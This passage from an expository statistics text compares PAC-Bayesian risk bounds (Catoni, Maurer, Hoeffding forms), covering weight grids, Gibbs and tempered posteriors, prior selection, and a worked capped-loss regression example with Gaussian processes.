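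When the training error is zero, the best β is infinite, and an analyst can choose that value in advance. Catoni shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with r(ρ) = 0 satisfies R(ρ) ≤ 1 − e^(−c). With c = 0.0230, this bound is 0.0227, while Maurer's is 0.0268. Catoni's bound gives no information about a posterior that makes any training errors, so an analyst who wants a second bound for that case must reserve part of δ for it.

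### A grid of weights

The usual remedy is to list K values of β before seeing the data and apply a union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). The inequality then holds simultaneously for every posterior and every listed β, so the analyst may report the smallest bound.

For example, let the list be 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 2.0, which makes 20 values. The penalty rises to

c = (20 + ln 400)/1000 = 0.0260,

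and the smallest bound, at β = 0.7, is 0.182. The correction has cost about 0.006. The gaps between the listed values cost almost nothing, because the bound changes slowly near its minimum. Without the correction, it is 0.179 at β = 0.5, 0.176 at 0.655 and 0.183 at 1. Far from the minimum the loss is much larger (β = 0.1 gives 0.341), so the list must at least reach the right region.

Lists of λ involve the same tradeoff between length and coverage. Alquier considers the whole numbers from 1 to n, which require a correction of ln n, and the powers of e between 1 and n, which require only about ln ln n. In the example, the whole numbers give a bound of 0.189. The seven powers of e up to 1000 require a small correction, but the nearest useful value is λ = 403, and the bound is 0.190. The ten powers of 2 give a better bound, 0.184 at λ = 512. The list of 20 evenly spaced values of β gives a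 smaller bound than any of these because it is short and happens to cover the right range closely.

Catoni's own version uses an infinite list of values for λ, the powers α^k of some number α > 1 for k = 0, 1, 2, .... It assigns α^k a failure probability of δ/[(k + 1)(k + 2)], and these probabilities add up to δ. With α = 2, the bound in the example is 0.189. This is slightly larger than the bound from the ten powers of 2, but the analyst does not need to set a largest λ.

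Maurer's bound has the same penalty as a list of 2√n values of β, which is about 63 values when n = 1000. A shorter list gives a tighter bound than Maurer's if one of its values is close enough to the best β.

### A fixed weight and a growing sample

A β that works well for one sample size can be poor for another. Suppose that n grows while the KL divergence stays the same. The penalty c goes to zero, and for a fixed β Catoni's bound tends to

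(1 − e^(−βr)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 1 and r = 0.10, this is 0.0952/0.6321 = 0.151. By then the training error almost equals the true risk, so the true risk is about 0.10, but more data cannot bring the bound below 0.151. The Hoeffding form is worse, because its term β/8 does not shrink either, and with β = 1 the bound stays at 0.225.

The weight per data point must therefore fall as the sample grows. Catoni derives an approximation to the best value,

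β ≈ √{2c/[r(1 − r)]},

which shrinks like 1/√n if the KL divergence is constant. In the example with n = 1000 it gives β = 0.715, and the bound there is 0.1765, almost the same as at the exact optimum. With n = 100,000 and the same KL divergence, the best β is about 0.07 and the bound is 0.107. An analyst who kept the old value of 0.655 would get 0.132. Maurer's bound needs no such adjustment and also gives 0.107.

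A grid has to follow the same rule. The smallest of the 20 values used above is β = 0.1, where the bound approaches 0.1046 as n grows. A grid of λ = 1, 2, 4 and so on avoids this floor because each λ corresponds to a smaller β as n grows.

### Is Catoni's bound always the tighter one?

For the same weight, Catoni's bound is never looser than the Hoeffding form, because the exact exponential moment never exceeds Hoeffding's bound on it. Neither Catoni's bound nor Maurer's is always tighter than the other. The following table gives the bounds on the averaged risk for three training errors, with n = 1000, KL(ρ‖π) = 20 and δ = 0.05.

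| Bound | r(ρ) = 0 | r(ρ) = 0.10 | r(ρ) = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding form, λ = 429 | 0.107 | 0.207 | 0.607 |
| Maurer, inverted numerically | 0.027 | 0.184 | 0.615 |
| Catoni, β = 0.655 | 0.047 | 0.176 | 0.615 |
| Catoni, β = 1 | 0.036 | 0.183 | 0.644 |
| Catoni, grid of 20 values | 0.030 | 0.182 | 0.613 |
| Catoni, best β in hindsight (not proven valid) | 0.023 | 0.176 | 0.606 |

At a training error of 0.10, a fixed β gives a tighter bound than Maurer's if it lies between about 0.42 and 1.02, so it can be roughly a third above or below the best value and still do better. At a training error of zero, both fixed values in the table give clearly looser bounds than Maurer's. The Hoeffding form is surprisingly tight at a training error of 0.50, where the variance is close to its maximum and λ = 429 suits the KL divergence.

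The belief that Catoni's bound is the tightest has some theoretical support. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Andrew Foong and co-authors proved that, for a given data set and posterior, no convex comparison function in the general theorem yields a smaller bound than Catoni's with the best β. But the best β depends on the data and may differ greatly between samples, while the analyst has to choose one β before seeing any data.

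Foong and co-authors illustrate this with an example in which the training error is always ½ and the KL divergence is 1 or 100 with equal probability. They report an average of 0.943 for Catoni's bound with the best single β and 0.836 for the inverted Bernoulli bound. These figures are unreliable. With n = 30 and δ = 0.1, the values used elsewhere in the paper, the 0.943 includes a bound of 1.06 for the larger KL divergence. The loss never exceeds 1, so this bound can be replaced with 1. Doing so and choosing β again lowers the average for Catoni's bound to 0.86, below the inverted Bernoulli bound's average of about 0.89.

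A larger sample does produce the effect they describe. Suppose n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the training error is still ½, and the KL divergence is 1 or 300 with equal probability. The best β is 0.18 when the divergence is 1 and 1.64 when it is 300. The best single β for both cases is 1.09, which gives bounds of 0.637 and 0.861, an average of 0.749. Maurer's bound gives 0.564 and 0.839, an average of 0.701. The bound with the grid of 20 values averages 0.699, because it can use a different β in each case.

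Foong and co-authors also prove a limit on how much a better comparison function could help. If the analyst fixes the function in advance, the resulting bound cannot be smaller on average than the hindsight version of Catoni's bound. If samples typically resemble the running case, the grid's 0.182 could therefore fall by no more than about 0.006 without a different kind of proof.

Their experiments tested the bounds on artificial classification tasks with one input and samples of only 30 or 60 points. The researchers trained neural networks on 80,000 of these tasks to produce priors and posteriors that minimized each bound on average. They tuned β in the same way, and in one version they also trained a network to represent the comparison function. On 1,024 new tasks, Maurer's bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound and the bound with the learned function were almost identical, and both nearly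 reached the theoretical limit. The tuning was legitimate because it used other data sets, but few analysts have thousands of similar problems for learning a good β.

Without that help the ranking tends to reverse. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), which concerns predictors defined by a small subset of their training data, reports that the Bernoulli form usually gives tighter bounds than Catoni's in practice, because an analyst is unlikely to pick the best weight before computing the bound. The two findings are compatible, since the comparison depends mainly on how well the analyst can predict the training error and the KL divergence.

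Foong and co-authors also compared these bounds with the simpler method of holding out test data. A test-set bound uses only points not used to choose the predictor, so it needs no KL divergence term. The Chernoff version inverts kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where n is now the number of test points. The binomial-tail version is tighter. It finds the largest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer would have probability at least δ. If a classifier makes 2 mistakes on 18 test points and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff limit is 0.328 and the binomial-tail limit is 0.269.

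In the experiments, Catoni's bound was slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound when the researchers used 40% of the data to construct the prior. The binomial-tail bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was tighter still. No choice of comparison function can close this gap completely, because when the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the general theorem can give at best the Chernoff bound. However, the predictor certified by the binomial-tail bound had learned from only 40% of the data, so its actual error rate was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayesian predictor, which had used all of the data.

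## Choosing the posterior, the weight and the prior

Computing any of these bounds requires choosing a posterior, a weight and a prior. In Bayesian regression, the posterior given by Bayes' rule minimizes a PAC-Bayesian bound, but at a weight too large for the bound to converge to the risk.

### The Gibbs posterior

As the change-of-measure inequality implies, the Gibbs posterior minimizes the general bound for a fixed λ. Written out, it is

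ρ_λ(f) = π(f) exp(−λr(f))/Z_λ,

where Z_λ is the average of exp(−λr(f)) over the prior. With h = −λr, the identity behind that inequality becomes

λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) − ln Z_λ.

The minimum of the left-hand side is therefore −ln Z_λ. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani et al., 2019) points out that Ψ depends on neither the training sample nor ρ, so the analyst can find the Gibbs posterior without knowing Ψ.

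The identity also shows that using a posterior ρ other than the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ increases the bound by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ. In the running regression with squared error, the Gibbs posterior for λ = 400 is a Gaussian with mean 0.4994 and variance 1/801. The Bayesian posterior, with variance 1/1601, has a divergence of 0.096 from it. Using the Bayesian posterior in the bound with λ = 400 therefore increases the bound by only 0.096/400, or about 0.0002. In larger models, an analyst often cannot sample from the Gibbs posterior and looks for the best Gaussian instead. Alquier shows that the bound also covers such variational approximations, since it holds for every ρ.

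### Bayes' rule and the marginal likelihood

Suppose that the loss is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y|x,w), instead of squared error. Then n times the empirical risk is minus the logarithm of the likelihood of the whole sample, and exp(−nr(w)) is the likelihood itself. With λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant, which is Bayes' rule. The constant Z_n, the likelihood averaged over the prior, is the marginal likelihood, or the evidence in MacKay's conjecture. It follows that

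minimum over ρ of [nr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)] = −ln(marginal likelihood).

In the running example, the loss at one point is 0.2258 + 2(y − wx)². Because of the factor 2, λ = 400 for this loss has the same effect as λ = 800 for squared error. The total training loss, averaged over the Bayesian posterior, is 290.82, and the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is 3.31. Their sum, 294.13, equals the negative log marginal likelihood given by the usual formula for a Gaussian model.

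Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, derived bounds for randomized estimators, and the same Gibbs posterior minimizes those bounds. According to Germain and colleagues, Zhang noted that the log-likelihood leads to the Bayesian posterior but did not mention the marginal likelihood. Peter Grünwald made the connection to the marginal likelihood in 2012, without computing explicit risk bounds. Germain and colleagues added such bounds and used them to explain why the marginal likelihood can choose between models, because it combines the training loss with a penalty for complexity.

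They illustrated this with an experiment from Christopher Bishop's textbook. They generated 15 points from y = sin(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance ¼, with x uniform between 0 and 2π, and fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 7. They gave each coefficient a Gaussian prior with variance 200 and set the model's noise variance to ½. The KL divergence rose with every added degree. The empirical risk fell sharply between degrees 2 and 3 and only slightly after that, so the marginal likelihood was highest for the cubic. On 1,000 new points, the risk tended to increase for degrees above 4.

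The experiment shows how the two parts of the marginal likelihood trade off on a single small sample, but it doesn't give a guarantee for any of the seven polynomials. Ranking models by marginal likelihood is the same as ranking them by their bounds only if the limit on Ψ is the same for each model. It can't be the same here, because x⁷ is about 390,000 at the right-hand end of the interval, so a typical degree-7 polynomial drawn from this prior has very large losses.

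Choosing the best of L models adds ln L to the penalty, by the usual union bound. Averaging over the models replaces the largest marginal likelihood in the formula with the sum of all of them, so when the limit is the same for every model, Germain and colleagues' bound for the average is always at least as tight.

For a regular model with d parameters and a large sample, the negative log marginal likelihood −ln Z_n is roughly the smallest total training loss plus (d/2) ln n, which is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) up to a factor of 2. In the running example this gives 290.32 + 3.00 = 293.31, and the exact value is 294.13. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) extends the approximation to models in which many parameter values give the same predictor, such as neural networks. The number that replaces d/2 can then be much smaller,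 because parameter directions in which the risk stays constant do not add to it.

### The weight that Bayes' rule implies

For a loss between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality limits Ψ/λ to λ(b − a)²/(8n). At λ = n, this is (b − a)²/8 however large the sample. Germain and colleagues print the term with a 2 in place of the 8, which is valid but four times larger than necessary; Shalaeva and co-authors give the sharper constant. With λ = √n the whole penalty is instead

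[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (b − a)²/8]/√n,

which goes to zero as long as the KL divergence grows more slowly than √n. But the Bayesian posterior does not minimize this bound. The minimizer is the Gibbs posterior with λ = √n, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/√n.

The sample size determines which of the two bounds is better. For a loss with a range of 1 and KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) = 6.31, as in the running example, the penalty at n = 400 is 0.141 for λ = n and 0.322 for λ = √n. If the 6.31 stays constant, √n becomes the better choice at about 2,500 points, and at a million points the penalty is 0.125 for λ = n and 0.006 for λ = √n. The best weight for 400 points is λ = √(8n × 6.31) = 142, which gives a penalty of 0.089. This weight is about 7 times √n, and at this sample size that factor, which "of order √n" leaves out, matters more than the order does.

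Catoni's 2007 inequality reduces the constant gap but does not remove it, because Bayes' rule corresponds to β = b − a and a fixed β leaves a gap. For a loss between 0 and 1 with a training error of 0.25, the bound tends to 0.350, so the gap is 0.100 instead of 0.125.

In the running example, if the model is right, the Bayesian posterior's averaged risk approaches 0.25, the risk of the best line, and the bound stays above it because of the method of proof. When the model is wrong, however, Bayes' rule itself can fail. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that minimizes n times the binary entropy of the training error plus κ times the KL divergence. Setting κ = 1 gives a Bayesian procedure that estimates the noise level from the data. Suppose that some posterior close to the prior has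 an error rate of L. They prove that, for the least favourable prior and data distribution, the error rate of the κ = 1 rule can tend to a value as high as 1 − 2^(−H(L)) as the sample grows, where H is the binary entropy in bits. For L = 0.10 this limit is 0.278, nearly three times the achievable error.

Their remedy is to let κ grow with the sample size, at best in proportion to √n up to logarithmic factors. This gives the data a total weight of order √n, as in the Hoeffding bound. Their proof of failure also applies to a full Bayesian posterior, but they do not know whether the remedy does.

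### Tempering and its critics

Statisticians call it tempering when they raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, known as the learning rate. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the result is the Gibbs posterior with λ = ηn. In the running regression, tempering has these effects:

| Learning rate η | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | r(ρ) for squared error | KL(ρ‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
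| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.4997 | 0.025 | 0.2506 | 3.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.4994 | 0.035 | 0.2512 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 (that is, 1/√n) | 0.4938 | 0.111 | 0.2624 | 1.83 |

The posterior widens, which lowers the KL divergence and raises the error of a randomly drawn line. The mean hardly moves.

The best-known argument for tempering in regression is an experiment in Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The best predictor is the constant zero, which passes exactly through the tails points. It belongs to the simplest model they consider, and they give that model substantial prior probability. The models are wrong only in assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Yet with 100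 points and polynomials up to degree 50, the ordinary Bayesian posterior overfits badly. In their main experiments, the posterior moves to increasingly complex models as the sample grows. Tempering with a learning rate of about 0.4 brings the predictions close to the best possible.

The marginal likelihood helps to explain this failure. It is a product of predictive densities, one for each data point given the earlier ones, and each density is an average over the posterior. Curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere can average to a density with a small variance at 0 and a larger one elsewhere. This density fits the data better than any single curve in the model, because each curve has constant noise. Bayes' rule thus favours collections of curves whose average has a high log-likelihood, even if each curve is a poor predictor in squared error.

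Grünwald's method for choosing η, SafeBayes, scores individual curves instead. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the points so far, and records the log loss on the next point, averaged over parameters drawn from that posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by Bayesian methods, which tempered the posterior far too little. They concede that whether real data cause similar trouble needs further study. One of their four versions of SafeBayes was uncompetitive, and none of the other three was clearly best.

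McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, object that tempering soon stops mattering for prediction. They prove that, for every η in a fixed positive range, the prediction averaged over the posterior becomes indistinguishable from that of the best-fitting parameter as the sample grows. In their simulations this already happens at moderate sample sizes, whether or not the model is correct, and finding the η that predicts best is then an ill-defined problem. They agree that tempering can help in small samples. Their proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best parameter, which it does not do in Grünwald and van Ommen's example. The proof also concerns averaged predictions, whereas the PAC-Bayesian bound measures the error of a randomly drawn line. In the table, going from η = 1 to 0.05 adds about 0.00004 to the training error of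 the posterior mean, but 0.012 to that of a randomly drawn line.

The weight √n is also a theoretical boundary. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) show in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* that the tempered posterior mean is equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate in large samples only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In the running example, η = 1/√n pulls the mean towards the prior by 0.0062, a quarter of the estimate's standard error of 0.025. With this η, the pull and the standard error shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the ratio stays near a quarter.

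Methods for choosing η give different values because they are designed for different goals, as *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes. Some are designed to give credible intervals the right coverage. In the earlier variant of the running example, where the noise variance was 0.25x², the posterior variance was a third of what it should have been, and η = 1/3 would correct it. Ray and co-authors simulated a regression that omits one relevant input. SafeBayes and ordinary cross-validation gave a roughly constant η, while cross-validation of the predictive density gave an η that shrank like 1/n, presumably because only a very wide posterior could make up for the model's underestimate of the noise variance. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another method.

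A PAC-Bayesian bound holds for any posterior, including one tempered with a data-driven η, so none of these methods invalidates it. Only the λ in the formula must be fixed in advance or come from a grid, and a mismatch between η and λ increases the bound by KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ. Some recent bounds remove this restriction on λ. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) uses a version of Catoni's inequality that holds for all weights at once but adds a term that depends only on n, much as Maurer's bound does. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) also minimizes over λ inside the theorem, with no union bound. The λ that minimizes the bound may not give the best predictor. Alquier warns that when the bound is loose, the Gibbs posterior with that λ is likely to perform poorly.

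### The scale of the prior

The prior enters the minimum of the linear bound only through −ln Z_λ, which depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same is true of most PAC-Bayesian bounds. The important property of a prior is the probability it gives to good predictors, and its average error can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, with n = 500 and λ = 100, a prior that splits its probability equally between a perfect classifier and one that is wrong half the time gives a bound of 0.062. A prior concentrated on a single classifier with a training error of 0.10 has a much lower average error but gives a bound of 0.155.

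For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, this probability depends on the standard deviation τ. In the running example, with the Bayesian posterior recomputed for each τ, the KL divergence is as follows:

| Prior standard deviation τ | Posterior mean | KL(ρ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4706 | 12.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.4988 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.4997 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 0.5000 | 5.49 |
| 100 | 0.5000 | 7.79 |

For a single coefficient, making the prior too wide adds little to the divergence, only about ln 10 = 2.30 for each tenfold increase in τ. Making it too narrow adds far more, because the divergence contains the term m²/(2τ²), where m is the posterior mean. With many coefficients, a wide prior also adds a lot. For 50 coefficients, a tenfold increase in τ adds about 115.

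Bayesians often choose τ by maximizing the marginal likelihood. Here that would give τ = 0.5 and appear to lower the KL divergence from 3.31 to 3.00. But the prior would then depend on the sample, which invalidates the bound. The reduction is small here, but tuning the prior's centre and width freely could bring the KL divergence to zero, as with the coin-flipping classifiers.

The valid method is to list the candidates beforehand and add a penalty for choosing among them. For the five values in the table, the penalty is ln 5 = 1.61, so the best total is 4.61. This is worse than fixing τ = 1 in advance, but much better than fixing τ = 0.1. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* similarly adds a penalty for choosing among K configurations, equal to the number of bits needed to record the choice.

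### A prior learned from part of the data

The prior may depend on data that the bound doesn't use. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to split the sample into two parts, learn the prior from one and evaluate the bound on the other. The posterior can still use both parts. This leaves a smaller n for the bound, and if half the data go to the prior, a penalty of order 1/√n becomes √(2/n), as *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) notes.

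Suppose the two halves of the running sample each have Σx² = 200, and their least-squares estimates are 0.475 and 0.525, a typical difference for samples of this size. Applying Bayes' rule to the first half gives a Gaussian with mean 0.4744 and variance 1/801, which becomes the new prior. Updating this prior with the second half gives the same posterior as before, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the data are used in one step or two. The KL divergence falls from 3.31 to 0.35.

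The split lowers the penalty only if it more than halves KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ), because halving n doubles the factor 1/n inside the square root. The confidence term ln(1/δ) does not shrink, so the KL term must fall by more than half. Here the sum falls by slightly less than half, from 6.31 to 3.35. For a loss with a range of 1 and the best fixed λ, the penalty therefore rises slightly, from 0.089 to 0.091. With ten coefficients that behave like this one, the split would lower it from 0.213 to 0.128.

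An analyst who has held out half the data could also fit the posterior on the first half alone and use the second as a test set. The KL divergence is then zero and the penalty is 0.087. Lines drawn from the first-half posterior have an average error of 0.2532 on the second half, compared with 0.2506 for the full posterior, but the smaller penalty outweighs this difference. Picard-Weibel and co-authors found the same pattern in published results for neural networks. In 13 of 14 cases, a plain test-set bound on the network that defined the prior was tighter than the PAC-Bayesian certificate. Those certificates also need a prior with a small variance, which keeps the posterior close to it, so almost all of the learning takes place before the bound is applied.

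They also show why deep learning seems to need learned priors. To certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 images with the Hoeffding form and δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error below about 1.65%. Even a prior that already sorts handwritten digits into 20 perfect clusters, with only each cluster's label left to guess, would by their estimate give such networks a probability of just 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

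Other schemes avoid setting data aside. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) uses cross-bounding for voting classifiers. This method learns a prior from each half of the sample and evaluates the corresponding posterior on the other half. The bound covers any weighted combination of the two posteriors. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) learns both the voting classifiers and the prior in this way.

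Recursive PAC-Bayes, which Wu and co-authors introduced in 2024, divides the sample into several parts and uses the posterior from each stage as the prior for the next. It rests on the decomposition

R(ρ_t) = [R(ρ_t) − κR(ρ_{t−1})] + κR(ρ_{t−1}),

where ρ_t is the posterior at stage t and κ is a fraction such as ½, unrelated to the κ of Zhu and co-authors. The analyst bounds the bracket directly and takes the last term from the previous stage, so looseness in an early bound counts for less at each later step. Seldin recommends making the parts grow geometrically, for example 50, 50, 100 and 200 points out of 400. A few points are enough to move a poor prior to a reasonable region, and half of the sample then remains for the final stage, where the KL divergence should be small.

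## A full calculation for regression with a capped error

The bounds for losses between 0 and 1 apply to regression once the analyst replaces squared error with the capped loss

min[(y − f(x))², B]

and divides it by B. The calculation then needs no assumption about the tails of the data. It still requires the training points to be independent draws from the distribution of future points, and the guarantee covers only the capped loss.

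### The procedure

1. Before looking at the data, fix the prior, the cap B, a list of K weights β and the confidence parameter δ.
2. Fit the model and choose a posterior ρ, by Bayes' rule or any other method.
3. Compute KL(ρ‖π).
4. Compute the capped training loss averaged over ρ, or an upper limit on it, and divide by B.
5. Compute c = [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(K/δ)]/n, evaluate Catoni's bound at each listed β and keep the smallest value.
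6. Multiply by B to return to the units of squared error.

The analyst may repeat steps 2 to 6 with as many posteriors as desired.

Step 4 has an exact solution when the prediction at each training input has a Gaussian distribution under ρ, as it does in the running example. Let d be the difference between the observed output and the mean prediction, s the standard deviation of the prediction, and b = √B. With u = (b − d)/s and v = (b + d)/s, the average capped loss at that point is

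B + (d² + s² − B)[Φ(u) + Φ(v) − 1] − s[(b + d)φ(u) + (b − d)φ(v)],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, give an equivalent formula, but the printed version has a sign error. For d = 0 and s = B = 1 it gives 1, where the correct value is 0.516.

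An upper limit on the average capped training loss is often enough. Capping can only lower a loss, and Catoni's bound increases with the training loss, so the analyst can use the uncapped average instead and the bound still holds.

### The running example

Let B = 4, so that the cap applies to errors larger than 2, which is four times the noise standard deviation. Let δ = 0.05, and let the 20 weights be 0.1, 0.2, ..., 2.0. The prior is N(0,1), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior.

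The three sums that describe the data do not determine the individual errors, so we can't compute the capped training loss exactly. It is at most the uncapped value of 0.2506, and the scaled loss is therefore at most 0.2506/4 = 0.0627. The penalty per data point is

c = (3.314 + ln 400)/400 = 9.306/400 = 0.0233.

The unrestricted minimum of Catoni's bound is near β = 0.79. The nearest listed weight is 0.8, which gives

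[1 − exp(−0.0501 − 0.0233)]/(1 − e^(−0.8)) = 0.07076/0.55067 = 0.1285.

Multiplying by 4 gives a bound of 0.514 on the averaged capped risk, which holds with probability at least 95% over training samples. If the model is correct, this risk is actually about 0.25, roughly half the bound.

The numerator of c consists of 3.314 for the KL divergence, 2.996 for confidence and another 2.996 for the list of weights. Fixing β = 0.8 in advance would have given 0.463.

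Widening the posterior also lowers the bound slightly. The weight β = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 320 for the scaled loss, or λ = 80 for squared error, while Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = 800. Tempering with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the posterior's λ from 800 to 80, which matches the bound. This lowers the KL divergence to 2.17, raises the scaled training loss to 0.0641 and gives a bound of 0.502.

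### Other bounds and other caps

Maurer's version of the Bernoulli bound uses ln(2√n/δ) instead of ln(K/δ), which makes the penalty here (3.314 + ln 800)/400 = 0.0250. Inverting the Bernoulli KL divergence numerically gives 0.1314, or 0.526 after multiplying by 4. The square-root form gives 0.0627 + 0.1118 = 0.1745, or 0.698, and is much looser because the scaled training loss is low. Catoni's bound beats the inverted one only because ln(K/δ), with 20 weights, is slightly smaller than Maurer's logarithmic term. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* found a similar order in a very different application, where a generalized Catoni bound was tighter on average than McAllester's bound and the inverted form.

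The cap has a larger effect than the choice between these two bounds. The values below all use Catoni's bound with the same 20 weights and an upper limit of 0.2506 on the training loss.

| Cap B | Cap applies to errors above | Best listed β | Bound on the capped risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.514 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.708 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.224 |

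For large caps the bound grows almost in proportion to B, because the last step multiplies the penalty by B. At B = 1 the true capped training loss may be below 0.2506. If the errors are Gaussian, the loss is about 0.231 and the bound falls to about 0.33.

The loss changes from row to row, so a smaller number in the last column is not a better guarantee. With B = 1, an error of 1 and an error of 1,000 count the same. The cap should therefore be set at the point where, in the application, a larger error does no further harm. Reeb and colleagues argue that many safety-critical systems have such a point, because they tolerate small deviations and all large ones are equally catastrophic.

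Squared error has a natural maximum in some problems. If the output is a proportion and the analyst restricts predictions to between 0 and 1, squared error never exceeds 1 and the capped risk equals the ordinary risk. Bounding the predictions alone is not enough; Alquier treats squared error as a bounded loss only when the outputs are bounded too.

An analyst unsure which cap to use can list several in advance and add the logarithm of the number of caps to the penalty. With four candidate caps, the bound at B = 4 rises from 0.514 to 0.537.

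Researchers in other fields use the same rescaling. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (2024) divides a loss with maximum B by B before inverting the Bernoulli bound. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues cap a classifier's logarithmic loss by keeping predicted probabilities at or above 0.00001, then divide by the largest possible loss, ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5.

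### What the capped bound leaves open

In the earlier example where one point in a thousand has an extra error of plus or minus 100, the uncapped risk is about 10.25, but the rare points add at most 4/1000 = 0.004 to the capped risk. An analyst whose sample contains none of these points would report 0.514, which applies only to the capped loss. Without an assumption about the tails, the uncapped squared error can exceed the bound on the capped loss by any amount.

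Every error of 2 or more has the maximum scaled loss of 1, so the bound limits the probability of such errors to 12.85%, averaged over lines drawn from the posterior.

An analyst interested mainly in this probability should use a tolerance loss, which is 1 when the prediction misses by more than 2 and 0 otherwise. If almost no line drawn from the posterior misses a training point by that much, the scaled training loss is zero, and Catoni's bound at β = 2 limits the probability to 2.7%. To report both this figure and the capped risk, the analyst has to divide δ between them.

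### Sampling error in the training loss

For neural networks and many other models, the average over ρ has no closed form. The analyst instead estimates it by drawing m predictors from ρ and averaging their capped losses over all the training points. This Monte Carlo estimate can fall below the true average by chance, which would make the computed bound too low.

The Bernoulli KL divergence supplies a correction. Let r̂ be the scaled Monte Carlo estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

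r(ρ)/B ≤ the largest p with kl(r̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ′)/m.

The analyst uses this upper limit as the training loss in Catoni's bound, and the final statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables* (Foong, Bruinsma and Burt, 2022) proves this inequality for averages of any variables between 0 and 1. The version that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use has ln(2/δ′) because it also guards against an estimate that is too high, a protection that an upper bound does not need.

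Setting δ = 0.04 and δ′ = 0.01 keeps 95% confidence in the running example. If 1,000 draws give an estimate of 0.0627, the upper limit on the scaled training loss is 0.0886 and the final bound is 0.654. Using ln(2/δ′) would raise the upper limit to 0.0907. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues made 150,000 draws for each certificate. With that many draws, the limit would fall to 0.0646 and the bound to 0.528, compared with a bound of 0.514 without sampling.

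The correction for 1,000 draws is much larger than the likely sampling error because it allows for losses that vary as much as coin tosses, whereas the training errors of lines from this posterior differ by only about 0.001. The draws must be new, because a set that the analyst used to tune ρ can't provide an unbiased estimate.

### Gaussian-process regression

Reeb and colleagues went further and trained regression models by minimizing the bound. Their models are Gaussian processes, distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) determines how the values at two inputs vary together. The kernel has adjustable hyperparameters, such as the distance over which the function changes appreciably.

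The KL divergence between two distributions over functions might seem impossible to compute. But the prior and the posterior agree on how the function behaves elsewhere once its values at the n training inputs are known, so only those n values contribute. Let v_i be the eigenvalues of the n × n kernel matrix, a_i the component of the training outputs along the i-th eigenvector, and σ² the noise variance. For a prior with mean zero,

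KL(ρ‖π) = ½ Σ [ln(1 + v_i/σ²) − v_i/(v_i + σ²) + v_i a_i²/(v_i + σ²)²].

The running example is the special case K(x, x′) = xx′. Its kernel matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, Σx² = 400, and the squared component of the outputs along its eigenvector is 200²/400 = 100. With σ² = 0.25, the formula gives 3.189 + 0.125 = 3.314, as before.

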